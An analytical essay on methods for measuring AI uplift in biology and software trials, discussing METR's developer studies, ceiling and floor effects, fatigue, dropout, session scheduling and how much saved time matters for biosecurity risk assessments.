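Two newer models became available during the trial, GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, so the AI-assisted arm's treatment changed partway through. This matters little for cell culture, because half of the arm had already completed it by late July. It could matter more for the RNA task, which opened late, and for anyone still working on DNA assembly in the last two weeks, but too few people completed either task to measure the effect.

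### Developers who felt faster and were slower

Biology has so little timing data that the most instructive experiment on speed comes from software. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin toss decided for each task whether they could use AI, which was mostly a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet built in. METR paid them $150 an hour with or without AI.

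Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The tasks on which they could use AI took 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% time saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers recorded their screens as they worked. METR's staff labelled 143 hours of the recordings at intervals of about ten seconds and used the reliable data to work out how the developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They were also idle slightly more often. On tasks with AI, checking and cleaning up its output took about 9% of the time, and waiting took about 4%. Developers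 accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they threw away much of the code they checked. One developer reported losing at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before starting again without it.

The developers' logged hours agreed with the recordings, with a slowdown of 24% by the logs and 25% by the recordings on tasks that had both. The developers were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would be long. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which a person can judge only by comparing the task they did with a version of it that never happened. So a participant's log of hours worked can be good evidence even when their estimate of hours saved has the wrong sign.

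It is unclear why the impression was so wrong. Becker and colleagues consider the possibility that working with AI is less tiring, so the hours feel shorter. The evidence for this is mixed. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using the AI editor after the study, but one developer noticed no difference.

In METR's trial, developers deliberately dropped 24 tasks, most often because they proved too hard, and failed to complete 13 others, divided almost evenly between the two conditions. Dropping hard tasks would distort the result if it happened more often in one condition than in the other. To check, Becker and colleagues looked only at developers who had completed all their assigned tasks and found a slowdown of 21%, much the same as for all developers.

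The slowdown probably doesn't carry over to novices in biology. These developers were experts working on their own code, and AI slowed them most on the kinds of task they had done before. They were also using models from early 2025. A beginner in a laboratory is in nearly the opposite position, and the Active Site results suggest that AI saves some time there. The gap between perceived and measured speed could still carry over, because novices have even less idea than experts of how long a task would have taken them without AI.

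Between week 2 and week 8 of the Active Site trial, participants without AI became more confident that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less confident that it was helping, even though they were ahead on cell culture. Their loss of confidence may have been reasonable, given how badly the models did on DNA assembly. But participants' opinions would have been a poor measure of speed, because confidence in AI rose among people who had never used it in the laboratory and fell among those with the best evidence of a benefit.

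### The 2026 follow-up and its missing tasks

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated its experiment with newer tools, but ran into problems that are relevant to measuring speed. METR (2026) reported data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part before, and their tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers' tasks took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

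METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him twenty hours but AI only two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. The tasks on which AI saves the most time were therefore the least likely to enter the data.

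Other tasks were submitted but never finished. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If the long, tedious tasks go unfinished when AI isn't available, the average time without AI covers mostly the quick ones, and AI looks less useful than it is. The same thing happened in the invented example where AI let the slowest participant finish. A restricted mean that counted abandoned tasks at the cut-off would correct for part of this, but not for the tasks that people never submitted.

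METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states more firmly that the new data suggest a material acceleration, in contrast to early 2025. The intervals alone don't support that claim, which also relies on what developers told METR and on the argument about missing tasks, which is sound as far as its direction goes. METR acknowledges that developers' own estimates of their speed can be quite unreliable, as its first trial showed. It seems likely that developers became faster between the two trials, but nobody has a good figure for how much.

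The biology trials avoid part of this problem because the researchers set the tasks, so participants can't hold back the ones they would most want AI for. METR lists fixed tasks as a possible remedy, along with shorter and more intensive experiments. But people can still refuse to join a trial that might assign them to work without AI, and refusals will probably become more common as people come to rely on it.

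METR also reports that some developers found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they did other work while an AI agent handled it. The same difficulty is likely to arise in biology soon, if it hasn't already. Suppose an agent works for an hour while its user spends ten minutes giving instructions and checking the result, and fifty minutes on another task. The first task took an hour by the clock and ten minutes of human effort. Which figure to use depends on whether the researchers want to know how soon the work is ready or how much labour it takes. A trial can report both if it records when each task starts and ends and which task the participant is working on at each moment.

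## When scores bunch at the top or bottom of the scale

Completion times can reveal an advantage even when the same share of participants finish in both arms. A trial that scores only the finished work lacks this information, and ceiling or floor effects can shrink its measured uplift no matter how useful the AI was. How much uplift these effects hide depends on how many participants score at the top or bottom of the scale.

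### What a cap does to an average

A person who gets the maximum mark may have deserved exactly that mark or a much higher one. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, therefore distinguish the observed score from the true score, which is what the person would have got on a scale without limits.

In an invented trial, the scale stops at 10. True scores average 8 in the internet-only arm and 9.5 in the AI-assisted arm, and in each arm they follow a bell curve with a spread (standard deviation) of 2. About 16% of the internet-only arm have true scores above 10, by 1.05 points on average, and the cap lowers that arm's average by 0.17. In the AI-assisted arm, 40% have true scores above 10, by 1.43 points on average, and the cap lowers the average by 0.57. The observed averages are about 7.8 and 8.9, so a true gap of 1.5 appears as 1.1.

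The general formula is

Observed mean = μ − σ × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))], where z = (c − μ)/σ

Here μ is the true mean, σ is the spread, c is the cap, and z is the distance from the mean to the cap in units of spread. Φ(z) is the share of people below the cap, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. The part in brackets is the average loss per person in units of spread. For the internet-only arm, z is 1 and the bracket is 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083. Multiplying by the spread of 2 gives a loss of 0.17 points. For the AI-assisted arm, z is 0.25 and the bracket is 0.286, which gives a loss of 0.57 points. For a floor, z is the distance from the mean down to the lowest mark, and the average loss becomes an average gain.

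The cap also reduces the spread of scores, to about 1.7 in the internet-only arm and 1.3 in the AI-assisted arm. The gap therefore falls only from 0.75 to 0.71 when measured in units of spread. A significance test would lose little power, but a reader would underestimate the uplift in points by more than a quarter.

A cap on scores distorts the median less than the mean. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort*, a study of test scores across age groups, recoded every simulated score above 33 as 33 and found that the mean dropped while the median was more robust. In the invented trial, fewer than half of each arm reach the cap, so the medians remain 8 and 9.5 and the gap between them is still 1.5.

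### The same lead at four time limits

The next invented example varies the number of hours. The scale runs from 0 to 10, the spread is again 2, and AI raises the true average by exactly 1.5 points however long people work. A true average below zero means that people are typically still some way from earning their first mark.

| Hours | True mean, internet-only | True mean, AI-assisted | Observed mean, internet-only | Observed mean, AI-assisted | Observed uplift |
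|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 4 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 8 | 9.5 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 11 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 0.3 |

Extending the session from 2 hours to 10 removes the floor effect and more than doubles the measured uplift. Extending it from 10 hours to 40 creates a ceiling effect that hides most of the uplift again. A researcher who sees no clear difference after 2 hours and responds by allowing 40 could find an even smaller one. The result looks much like that of a trial in which AI only makes people faster and the internet-only arm catches up. Here the internet-only arm is still behind, but the scale doesn't go high enough to show it.

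### Looking for bunching in the published trials

Researchers can easily blame a null result on a ceiling effect, but it is hard to establish afterwards whether they are right. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods*, recount a dispute over a 2008 psychology experiment in which words about cleanliness made people judge moral lapses less harshly. A replication found no such difference, and the original researcher replied that too many participants had given the maximum rating for a difference to appear. Others reanalysed the data in several ways and still found no effect. The two sides never agreed on how to demonstrate a ceiling effect or measure its impact.

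Researchers who use questionnaires have rules of thumb for detecting floor and ceiling effects. *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure*, a study of older patients in Japan, counts a floor or ceiling effect as present when more than 15% of people get the lowest or highest possible score. *Investigation of causes of ceiling effects on working alliance measures* adds one to two standard deviations to the mean and checks whether the total reaches the maximum score. Both cut-offs are arbitrary, but they at least take into account the spread of scores as well as the average.

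By these standards RAND's exercise did not have much of a floor problem, even though none of the plans reached 7, where the satisfactory band of Mouton and colleagues' scale begins. The viability scores ranged from 1.25 to 5.24 and were not bunched at 1, the bottom of the scale. Subtracting two standard deviations from the red cells' averages gives about 2.4 for the internet-only arm and 1.3 for the AI-assisted arm, both above 1.

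A few plans did receive the lowest mark. The LLM A cell in the third scenario averaged 1.25 for biology from four experts. If they gave whole marks, as the published averages suggest, three must have given the lowest mark and the fourth a 2. At least one expert also gave the lowest mark for operations to an LLM B cell in the first scenario. Both cells had AI, and no internet-only cell averaged below 2.75 on either half of its plan. A scale that went lower could therefore have made the AI-assisted arm look worse, so the bottom of the scale is a poor explanation for RAND's failure to find a benefit, and the small number of cells is a much better one.

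In OpenAI's trial, only ideation, the stage of coming up with an idea, may have had a ceiling, because it was the one task where more than a few people scored 9 or 10 for accuracy. OpenAI doesn't report the share who did. Even if the ceiling hid 0.4 points on that task, as in the invented trial, it would lower the average over the five tasks by only 0.08, compared with the experts' gain of 0.88.

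OpenAI's study also had a clear floor effect in its innovation scores, with graders rating answers consistently low. OpenAI suggests that participants relied on well-known techniques because they didn't need new ones. If so, longer sessions would not have raised the scores.

A high pass mark can create a floor effect even when the scores themselves are not bunched at the bottom of the scale. OpenAI wanted to know how many answers were good enough to be worrying, so it counted those that scored at or above a threshold. Only a 10 meant successful execution, but so few people scored 9 or 10 that those thresholds yielded nothing useful, and OpenAI reported results for 7 and 8 instead. Suppose scores in the two arms are normally distributed, with true averages of 5 and 6 and a standard deviation of 2. Then 16% of one arm and 31% of the other would reach a pass mark of 7, but only 2% and 7% would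 reach 9. With 25 people in each arm, 2% and 7% amount to about one person and two people.

At thresholds of 7 and 8, experts with GPT-4 passed more often. The increase was not statistically significant, though OpenAI describes the effect on the total number of passes as moderately large. Lowering the threshold made the comparison possible, but it meant passing answers that don't meet OpenAI's own definition of success.

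### The floor at Active Site

The laboratory trial had the most serious floor problem of the three. Only nine participants finished across both arms. The ratio of the AI arm's completion rate to the internet arm's was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut people's chances of finishing to about a quarter or multiplied them by about two and a half. One more success in the AI arm would have made the counts equal.

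Few people had predicted a figure as low as the 6.6% seen in the internet-only arm. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19%, based on pilot simulations, and specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) predicted 12% in a survey.

| Task in the core sequence | Internet-only success assumed in planning | Internet-only success observed |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% |
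| DNA assembly | 58.5% | 18% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% |

Requiring all three tasks made the floor worse, because a person had to clear every hurdle to count at all.

Hong and colleagues describe success at cell culture as much higher than anticipated, since people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Their own sample-size calculation used 53%, however, so the surprise probably concerns what specialists had believed about the task. The internet-only arm's 55% left ample room for improvement, and the AI-assisted arm reached 69%. Of the five tasks, cell culture was the only one where both arms ended near the middle of the scale, and it also had the best evidence of uplift. AI may have helped most there, but a test also detects differences best in the middle of its range.

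In the same trial, pipetting success rates rose from near the bottom of the scale to near the top. On the first day, too few participants would have passed for a comparison to show much difference between the arms. By the eighth week, about 80% of each arm had passed, which left little difference to detect.

### Remedies and their costs

Partial credit is the usual remedy when scores bunch at the bottom. Hong and colleagues counted how many of 22 steps people reached, which revealed differences that the final pass marks did not show. Mouton and colleagues similarly propose dividing the two broad criteria for written plans into finer ones, because two plans can both score 4.00 for biology for very different reasons. Finer marking takes more of the experts' time, and somebody has to decide how much each step is worth.

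Counting completed steps has a deeper problem, because a person who completes six of seven has still not produced anything. Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further are more likely to finish eventually. That is plausible, but in their own DNA task AI users led at every step until the last, where the internet-only arm overtook them. OpenAI's rubric, which withheld credit for advanced steps when a basic one was missing, is closer to how real projects fail, but it pushes scores towards the bottom. A trial could record both kinds of score, provided the researchers choose the main one beforehand.

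Milestones are a form of partial credit that takes less work, with one intermediate goal for each task. Active Site set them in advance, and the results were mixed.

| Task | Reached milestone, internet-only | Reached milestone, AI-assisted | Lead with AI at the milestone (points) | Lead with AI in full success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 64.5% | 75.3% | +11 | +14 |
| DNA assembly | 23.7% | 28.6% | +5 | −3 |
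| Virus production | 13.2% | 13.0% | 0 | +6 |
| RNA measurement | 9.2% | 18.2% | +9 | +4 |

None of the differences at the milestones was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they placed the milestones fairly late, so a person who had made substantial progress could look the same as one who had barely begun. The virus task's milestone can't have been a true halfway point, because fourteen AI-assisted people passed the task but only ten reached the milestone. This may be partly because the researchers cut the pass mark to a fifth of its original value after the trial, having concluded that the supplies they had provided made the original unrealistic. They did this before learning who was in which arm, so they could not have deliberately favoured either side.

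When scores bunch at the top of the scale, the tasks need to be harder. Specialists have to write and mark harder tasks, and participants need more hours to attempt them, which brings back the expense that short sessions avoid. In dual-use biology, harder questions may also have more sensitive answers. A set of tasks ranging from easy to very hard is more reliable than a single well-chosen task, because some of the tasks should produce mid-scale scores even if the researchers misjudge the difficulty.

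Researchers will misjudge a task's difficulty less often if they run a pilot first. Šimkovic and Träuble recommend studies that calibrate a measure before anyone relies on it, and Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots or longer trials. The internet-only arm matters most in a pilot, and it needs the full time planned for the trial, because a one-day pilot of an eight-week task reveals little about how far participants will have got by week eight.

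Full-length pilots take many hours, though, and small ones give weak evidence. Suppose ten people spend 156 hours each on Active Site's core sequence without AI, or 1,560 hours in all. If the true completion rate is 19%, the chance that nobody finishes is about one in eight. If it is 6.6%, the chance is about one in two. A pilot with no finishers would therefore suggest a floor but not prove it. Thirty people would distinguish the two rates much better, but would need 4,680 hours. OpenAI also notes that every round of testing exposes a new group of people to information about biological threats. It tried to limit how many people were exposed, and a pilot adds to that number.

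Tobit models can adjust for capped scores without extra participants. They treat a full mark as "at least 10" instead of exactly 10, much as survival methods treat a censored time. Wang and Li report that such models consistently do better than ignoring the cap, and cite a review in which more than 57% of articles using t-tests with capped data had ignored it. But the model has to assume a distribution for the unobserved scores, usually a normal one. If nearly everyone has full marks, the estimate depends almost entirely on that assumption. Rank-based tests are another option, and Šimkovic and Träuble found that they performed best on discrete scores. OpenAI repeated its analysis with a rank-based test and reached the same conclusion.

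### A ceiling or a plateau

Scores can also level off because people have reached the limit of what they can do. Wang and Li treat this case separately. Scores at such a plateau are true values, so a Tobit model would estimate higher scores than people could have earned.

When an arm's average score levels off, the score at which it does so helps distinguish a ceiling effect from a real plateau. If the average settles at 6 out of 10 and few people have full marks, the arm has not reached the top of the scale. If many people have full marks, interim answers can help show whether those below 10 are still improving. If they are, the average is slowing because more and more people have reached 10. Otherwise, the arm has plateaued. Researchers would need to follow the same individuals over time, since the people still below 10 late in a session are the slower ones.

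A more direct check is to give everyone with full marks a harder version of the task. If their scores spread out, the original scale did not capture the differences between them.

The differences hidden by a scale's upper limit sometimes don't matter. OpenAI defined a 10 for accuracy as successful completion of the task. If both arms averaged close to 10 on such a scale, it would be sensible to conclude that people could already complete that step with a search engine and that AI could at most save them time. A cap on a quiz score is different, because someone with full marks may still be unable to do the work the quiz is meant to represent.

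Pipetting results at Active Site showed signs of both a plateau and a ceiling. The share of people who passed levelled off at about 80%, which looks like a plateau, although some of the rest had left the trial. The pass mark was a ceiling for those who passed, since someone with an error of 1% got the same result as someone with 5%. That could have hidden a real advantage if the later tasks demanded more precision than the pass mark did.

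## Session length, fatigue and dropping out

Some participants who never passed the pipetting test at Active Site had stopped coming to the laboratory. A one-afternoon trial rarely loses people this way, but its participants work in one stretch and may be tired by the end. How researchers divide the same number of hours can therefore affect scores, and may help one arm more than the other.

### Twenty hours in long and short sessions

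Long sessions lose time to tiredness, and short ones lose it to starting again. An invented participant has 20 hours in total. At the start of each session she needs s hours to find her place, and each hour that passes slows her by 10% of her rested speed. A session of L hours then gives her the equivalent of

(L − s) − 0.05 × (L² − s²)

hours of rested work. The first bracket is the time left after she has found her place, and the rest is what tiredness takes away. If finding her place takes 20 minutes, the 20 hours are worth very different amounts.

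| Session length | Number of sessions | Rested work from 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 | 12.4 hours |
| 2 hours | 10 | 14.7 hours |
| 4 hours | 5 | 14.4 hours |
| 5 hours | 4 | 13.7 hours |
| 10 hours | 2 | 9.3 hours |

AI might shorten the restart, because a saved conversation shows where the person left off. If it halved the 20-minute restart, the participant would gain 3.3 hours of rested work in one-hour sessions, but only 0.8 hours in four-hour sessions and 0.3 hours in ten-hour sessions. A trial with many short sessions would then show more uplift than one with the same total hours in a few long sessions.

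The formula doesn't account for the forgetting and thinking that happen between sessions. Some laboratory work also continues when no one is there. For example, Active Site's participants got sequencing results within 24 hours, so they could send off a sample at the end of one session and use the result in the next. Eight-hour days would have fitted the same 156 hours into about 20 working days, leaving half as many nights for results to arrive and cells to grow.

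There is some evidence that people do better when demanding sessions are further apart. The economists Ian Fillmore and Devin Pope studied pupils who took exactly two Advanced Placement exams, American tests of university-level material, in the same year. According to *"Cognitive Fatigue" and Task Performance* (2013), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, having ten days between the exams instead of one raised the probability of passing both by 8 percent. The extra days gave pupils time to revise as well as rest, so the result can't be attributed to rest alone.

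### Feeling tired and scoring worse

The evidence that tiredness lowers scores within a single sitting is weaker than most people would expect. In *Test length and cognitive fatigue* (2009), 239 first-year university students each took three versions of the SAT, lasting three and a half, four and a half and five and a half hours. The order varied so that practice would not favour any one length. Students reported more fatigue the longer they worked, but their average scores were higher on the two longer tests than on the shortest. Personality, interests and motivation were better predictors of reported fatigue than test length was.

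A smaller experiment had a similar result. Liu, Allspach and colleagues randomly assigned 97 people to three groups to test whether adding a writing section to the SAT would tire them enough to affect their performance. They concluded in *A Study of Fatigue Effects from the New SAT* (2004) that the longer test may make people feel tired but did not affect how they performed. With about 32 people per group, though, the trial would probably have missed an effect smaller than half a standard deviation.

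Jensen, Berry and Kummer (2013), in *Investigating the Effects of Exam Length on Performance and Cognitive Fatigue*, gave university students biology exams that asked them to apply concepts and analyse data. One class of 76 took three 50-question exams, and another class of 79 took the same exams with 50 more questions mixed into each. The class with longer exams scored 5 to 6 percentage points higher on the shared questions in every exam. It also did at least as well on the second half of each exam as on the first, although some students complained of tiredness. The researchers didn't assign students to classes at random, and the class with longer exams knew more biology at the start. They adjusted for this, but the adjustment may not have removed all of the difference.

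Students with the longer exam spent about 30% less time on each question. They took 125 minutes on average for 100 questions, while the other class took 88 minutes for 50. Neither class had a time limit, so a long list of tasks may by itself change how much time people spend on each one.

The largest study, Sievertsen, Gino and Piovesan's *Cognitive fatigue influences students' performance on standardized tests* (2016), did find a very small decline. It used two million computer-based tests taken by Danish pupils aged 8 to 15. Test times were largely a matter of chance because teachers had to book a computer room. Scores fell by 0.9% of a standard deviation for every hour later in the day, and rose by 1.7% after a break of 20 to 30 minutes. Weaker pupils were affected most, with an hourly loss of 1.3% and a gain from breaks of 2.7% near the bottom of the range of scores. At the top, the hourly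 loss was 0.4% and breaks made no difference.

Questions have since arisen about the data in some of Gino's other papers. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her co-authors account for their work with her, Sievertsen says that only he had access to the Danish data and that Gino took no part in the analysis. He has published his code, and other researchers can apply to Statistics Denmark for the data.

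On a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 2, a loss of 0.9% of a standard deviation an hour would be 0.09 points over five hours, about a tenth of the gain OpenAI measured among its experts. But the Danish study measured the effect of starting a test later in the school day, not of working on it for longer. Adults who spend five hours reading virology papers could tire much more.

Hodas et al. (2018), in *Model of Cognitive Dynamics Predicts Performance on Standardized Tests*, found that among people answering practice questions online, accuracy and learning fell as a session went on and recovered after long breaks. These people presumably decided when to start and stop, which makes it hard to separate the effects of tiredness from differences between people who keep going and people who stop early.

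The type of work may explain some of the disagreement. According to Jensen and colleagues, a review by Liu and colleagues found that fatigue affects repetitive, low-stakes tasks but doesn't seem to affect complex, varied, high-stakes ones. Biology trials fall in between, because their tasks are complex and varied but participants have much less at stake than students taking the SAT.

### Tiredness in OpenAI's single session

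The typical OpenAI participant took less time than the students in the shortest of the three SAT sessions, so severe tiredness seems unlikely for most participants. OpenAI doesn't mention any scheduled breaks.

OpenAI randomized the order of tasks to even out the effects of practice. This also spreads the effects of tiredness evenly across the tasks, but doesn't remove them. If a participant's score drops by 0.3 points with each successive task, they lose nothing on the first of the five tasks and 1.2 points on the last, so the average score on each task is about 0.6 points too low. If both arms tire at the same rate, the loss cancels out, so tiredness doesn't change the measured uplift.

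People in the different arms may not tire at the same rate, however. An AI model spares people some reading, and OpenAI's participants opened fewer web pages when they had one. But people have to check what the model writes, and one of RAND's cells found that this took more and more effort. In the invented example below, a rested person scores 6 without AI and 7 with it, an uplift of 1 point.

| Position in the session | Reading tires people more: internet-only | Reading tires people more: AI-assisted | Checking tires people more: internet-only | Checking tires people more: AI-assisted |
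|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Second | 5.7 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Third | 5.4 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Fourth | 5.1 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Fifth | 4.8 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Average | 5.4 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 6.2 |

The measured uplift is 1.4 points if reading is more tiring than checking, and 0.6 points if checking is more tiring. Spreading the five tasks over five days would give about 1 point in both cases, provided that people neither learned nor forgot anything in between.

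OpenAI could check whether one arm tired more than the other by comparing their scores on the first task each person did, the second, and so on. It already has the data for this but reports no scores by position. The only hint is participants' ratings of task difficulty, which did not differ significantly between the arms. A very tired person would probably rate a task as harder, so a large difference in tiredness is less likely, though not ruled out.

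Scores by task order would still mix the effects of tiredness and practice. About half of OpenAI's students used language models every day, but very few of the experts did, so many experts in the AI-assisted arm were learning a new tool during the session, while the internet-only experts used a familiar one. The AI-assisted experts' lead could have grown from task to task for that reason alone. OpenAI found no effect of earlier experience on accuracy, but the groups it compared were small. Researchers could separate tiredness from practice by giving a random half of each arm a proper break before the last two tasks, since a break would reduce tiredness without undoing the practice.

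### Active Site's thirty-nine sessions

In Active Site's trial, Hong and colleagues kept sessions to four hours and ran them twice each weekday, from 8 am to noon and from 1 pm to 5 pm. Participants chose the morning or the afternoon, and an independent statistician then randomly assigned the people in each group to the two arms. They did this because the arms worked in separate rooms and each needed enough benches, but it also made it unlikely that one arm would have many more afternoon participants than the other.

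The rules barred participants from studying the tasks outside their sessions, and participants could use the trial's laptops and phones only during study hours. Without these rules, the 156 hours in the laboratory would have been only part of the time spent on the tasks, and the internet-only arm could have used a chatbot in the evening. Four people in that arm admitted using AI, and the true number may be higher because another seven gave no answer.

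Attendance averaged 37 of 39 sessions, which is high for a trial of this length. Applicants had to be available for the whole period, and Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. The attendance rule required a person to come to at least 35 sessions or succeed at all five tasks before the end, and 128 of the 153 participants met it, 64 in each arm.

Each day, participants also filled in a standard workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, for each task they had worked on. Hong and colleagues averaged the answers by week.

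| Average rating | Internet-only, week 1 | Internet-only, week 8 | AI-assisted, week 1 | AI-assisted, week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Time pressure | 3.7 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Effort | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Frustration | 5.1 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Performance | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 5.1 |

Hong and colleagues describe effort, frustration and performance as similar in the two arms throughout. That seems fair for effort and frustration, where the gaps are at most 0.4 points and individual ratings typically vary by about 2, but less obvious for performance, where the arms were 0.8 points apart in the first week. On the usual form of this questionnaire, a high performance rating means that people think they did badly. The published table doesn't specify whether Active Site kept that direction, so the AI-assisted arm could have felt either more or less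 successful.

Ratings of effort and frustration fell in both arms over the eight weeks, so they give no sign that participants wore out. But the questionnaire has no question about tiredness, and weekly averages can't show whether the fourth hour of a session went worse than the first. The week 8 ratings also exclude anyone who had already dropped out, including any who quit because they were frustrated.

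### Counting the people who leave

A long trial can lose many participants even if few leave on any given day. If 0.45% of the remaining participants quit after each session, a trial with 39 sessions loses 16% of its participants, which is the share of Active Site's participants who left early or missed too many sessions.

How researchers count people who drop out can change a trial's result. Suppose each arm starts with 100 people, 40 of whom would succeed if they stayed, with or without AI. Twenty people in the internet-only arm get stuck and leave, but nobody leaves the AI-assisted arm, perhaps because a chatbot can always suggest something else to try. If all 20 would have failed anyway, the success rate among those who stayed is 50% (40 of 80) in the internet-only arm and 40% in the AI-assisted arm. Excluding the dropouts therefore makes AI look harmful, while counting them as failures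 gives the correct result of 40% in both arms.

If the 20 left for other reasons, such as a new job, and 8 of them would have succeeded, counting them as failures gives the internet-only arm a 32% success rate against 40% for the AI arm, which makes AI look helpful. Leaving them out gives 40% in both arms. Either method can therefore mislead. Counting everyone preserves the original random groups and treats giving up as an outcome, which matters because a tool that keeps people from abandoning a dangerous project has helped them, even if it teaches them nothing.

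Hong and colleagues counted participants who dropped out as failures in their main analysis, which measured what happened to everyone offered AI. In their time analyses, they estimated what would have happened if nobody had dropped out, so they treated dropouts' times as censored.

The arms lost nearly the same number of people, 12 without AI and 13 with it, so the choice made little difference in this trial. Two of the 13 left within 48 hours and never opened the AI tools. The published figures for cell culture imply that two of the people lost from each arm had succeeded at it. All nine people who completed the core sequence met the attendance rule.

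Similar dropout numbers don't prove that the same kinds of people left each arm. Ten of the 12 who left the internet-only arm and 11 of the 13 who left the AI-assisted arm had not succeeded at cell culture. If all ten would have succeeded had they stayed and none of the 11 would have, AI's lead of 13.6 percentage points would shrink to 0.4. In the opposite case, it would grow to about 28. Both extremes are very unlikely, but they show how much 25 dropouts could affect the result of a trial with 153 participants.

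### The same hours on different schedules

None of the four trials randomly assigned people to different session patterns with the same total hours. Comparing the trials can't isolate the effect of session pattern either, because their tasks, participants and models also differ.

A direct test of how the schedule affects uplift would need four groups. Half the participants would have AI and half would not, and within each half, some would work 12 hours over two days and others the same 12 hours over three weeks. With N participants in equal groups and a standard deviation of σ, the overall uplift compares one half of the participants with the other, so its variance is 4σ²/N. The effect of the schedule on uplift is the difference between two uplifts, each measured on only half the participants, so its variance is 16σ²/N. Detecting a schedule effect as large as the uplift therefore takes four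 times as many participants as detecting the uplift, and detecting an effect half that size takes 16 times as many.

A trial would need fewer participants if each one worked under both schedules, as the 239 students did with three lengths of the SAT, because each person would serve as their own comparison. However, biology trials would need pairs of equally hard tasks, whereas the SAT already has interchangeable versions. Participants would also carry what they learned under the first schedule into the second. Varying the order of the schedules would even out some of this practice effect, and keeping each participant in the same arm throughout would prevent anyone from bringing the AI's answers into the internet-only arm.

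## How many hours to allow, and whose situation they stand for

Researchers have to set a time limit before they know how fast people work on the task, and the right limit depends on what they count as help. If a long trial scores only the finished work, for example, saving time doesn't count as help.

### Whether saved time counts as uplift

The argument for ignoring speed is that attackers can take their time. OpenAI conceded that they are unlikely to face a five-hour limit, and McCaslin and colleagues write that threat models often involve highly motivated, persistent people. If such a person can find something in three weekends with a search engine, finding it in one with AI changes very little. On this view, AI makes the world more dangerous only if it raises the level people can eventually reach, however long they work.

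Some of the trial teams' reasoning depends on speed being irrelevant, though none of them argues this outright. Mouton and colleagues played down their models' troubling answers because the same material was online. That is a claim about what people can find, however long it takes them. The team set out to learn whether a model makes planning "more effective or more efficient", but they scored only effectiveness.

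Others do count time. Zhang and colleagues describe the worry as AI reducing the expertise, time or resources that a novice needs, and OpenAI measured time taken as one of its five outcomes. The best argument for counting time is that real projects rarely end because someone has exhausted every possibility. People lose interest, run out of money or get caught. Mouton and colleagues quote earlier research which found that having to avoid police notice with limited means severely hampers attackers. Faster work leaves less time for any of this to happen.

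A small model shows when each side is right. Suppose each attempt at a project takes d weeks and succeeds with probability p. In any week, the person gives up or gets caught with probability h. The chance of lasting through one attempt is s = (1 − h)^d. A person either succeeds on the first attempt, with probability sp, or fails but is still going, with probability s(1 − p), and is then back at the start. The chance of ever succeeding is therefore

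F = sp + s(1 − p)F, which gives F = sp / (1 − s(1 − p))

With an invented success rate of 10% per attempt, halving the length of an attempt from four weeks to two has these effects:

| Weekly chance of giving up or getting caught | Ever succeeds, four-week attempts | Ever succeeds, two-week attempts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 98% | 1.02 |
| 2% | 54% | 71% | 1.30 |
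| 10% | 16% | 30% | 1.87 |

Halving the time per attempt nearly doubles the chances of someone likely to quit within a few months, but doesn't help someone who is perfectly patient and undetectable. In the third row, doubling the success rate per attempt instead would raise the chance from 54% to 70%, almost exactly as much as halving the time does. So speed can matter as much as skill, but it doesn't help if p is zero.

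The model overstates the benefit of speed in one respect, because it assumes that AI halves the length of the whole attempt. AI can shorten reading and planning, but cells still take days to grow. If planning takes seven weeks of a year-long project, halving it shortens the project by only about 7%. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what share of a real project is work that AI speeds up, which the trials don't measure.

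Saved time probably does count, but for less than a higher plateau. Measuring either one favours a long time limit. Comparing plateaus requires both arms to level off, and under the formula used earlier, the slower arm takes about three times its time constant to reach 95% of its plateau. Comparing speed requires most people without AI to finish, since otherwise their completion times are censored. A trial would record final scores to compare plateaus, or the time at which each person reached a fixed standard to compare speed. The main justifications for a short limit are cost, security or an interest in people who would give up after an afternoon.

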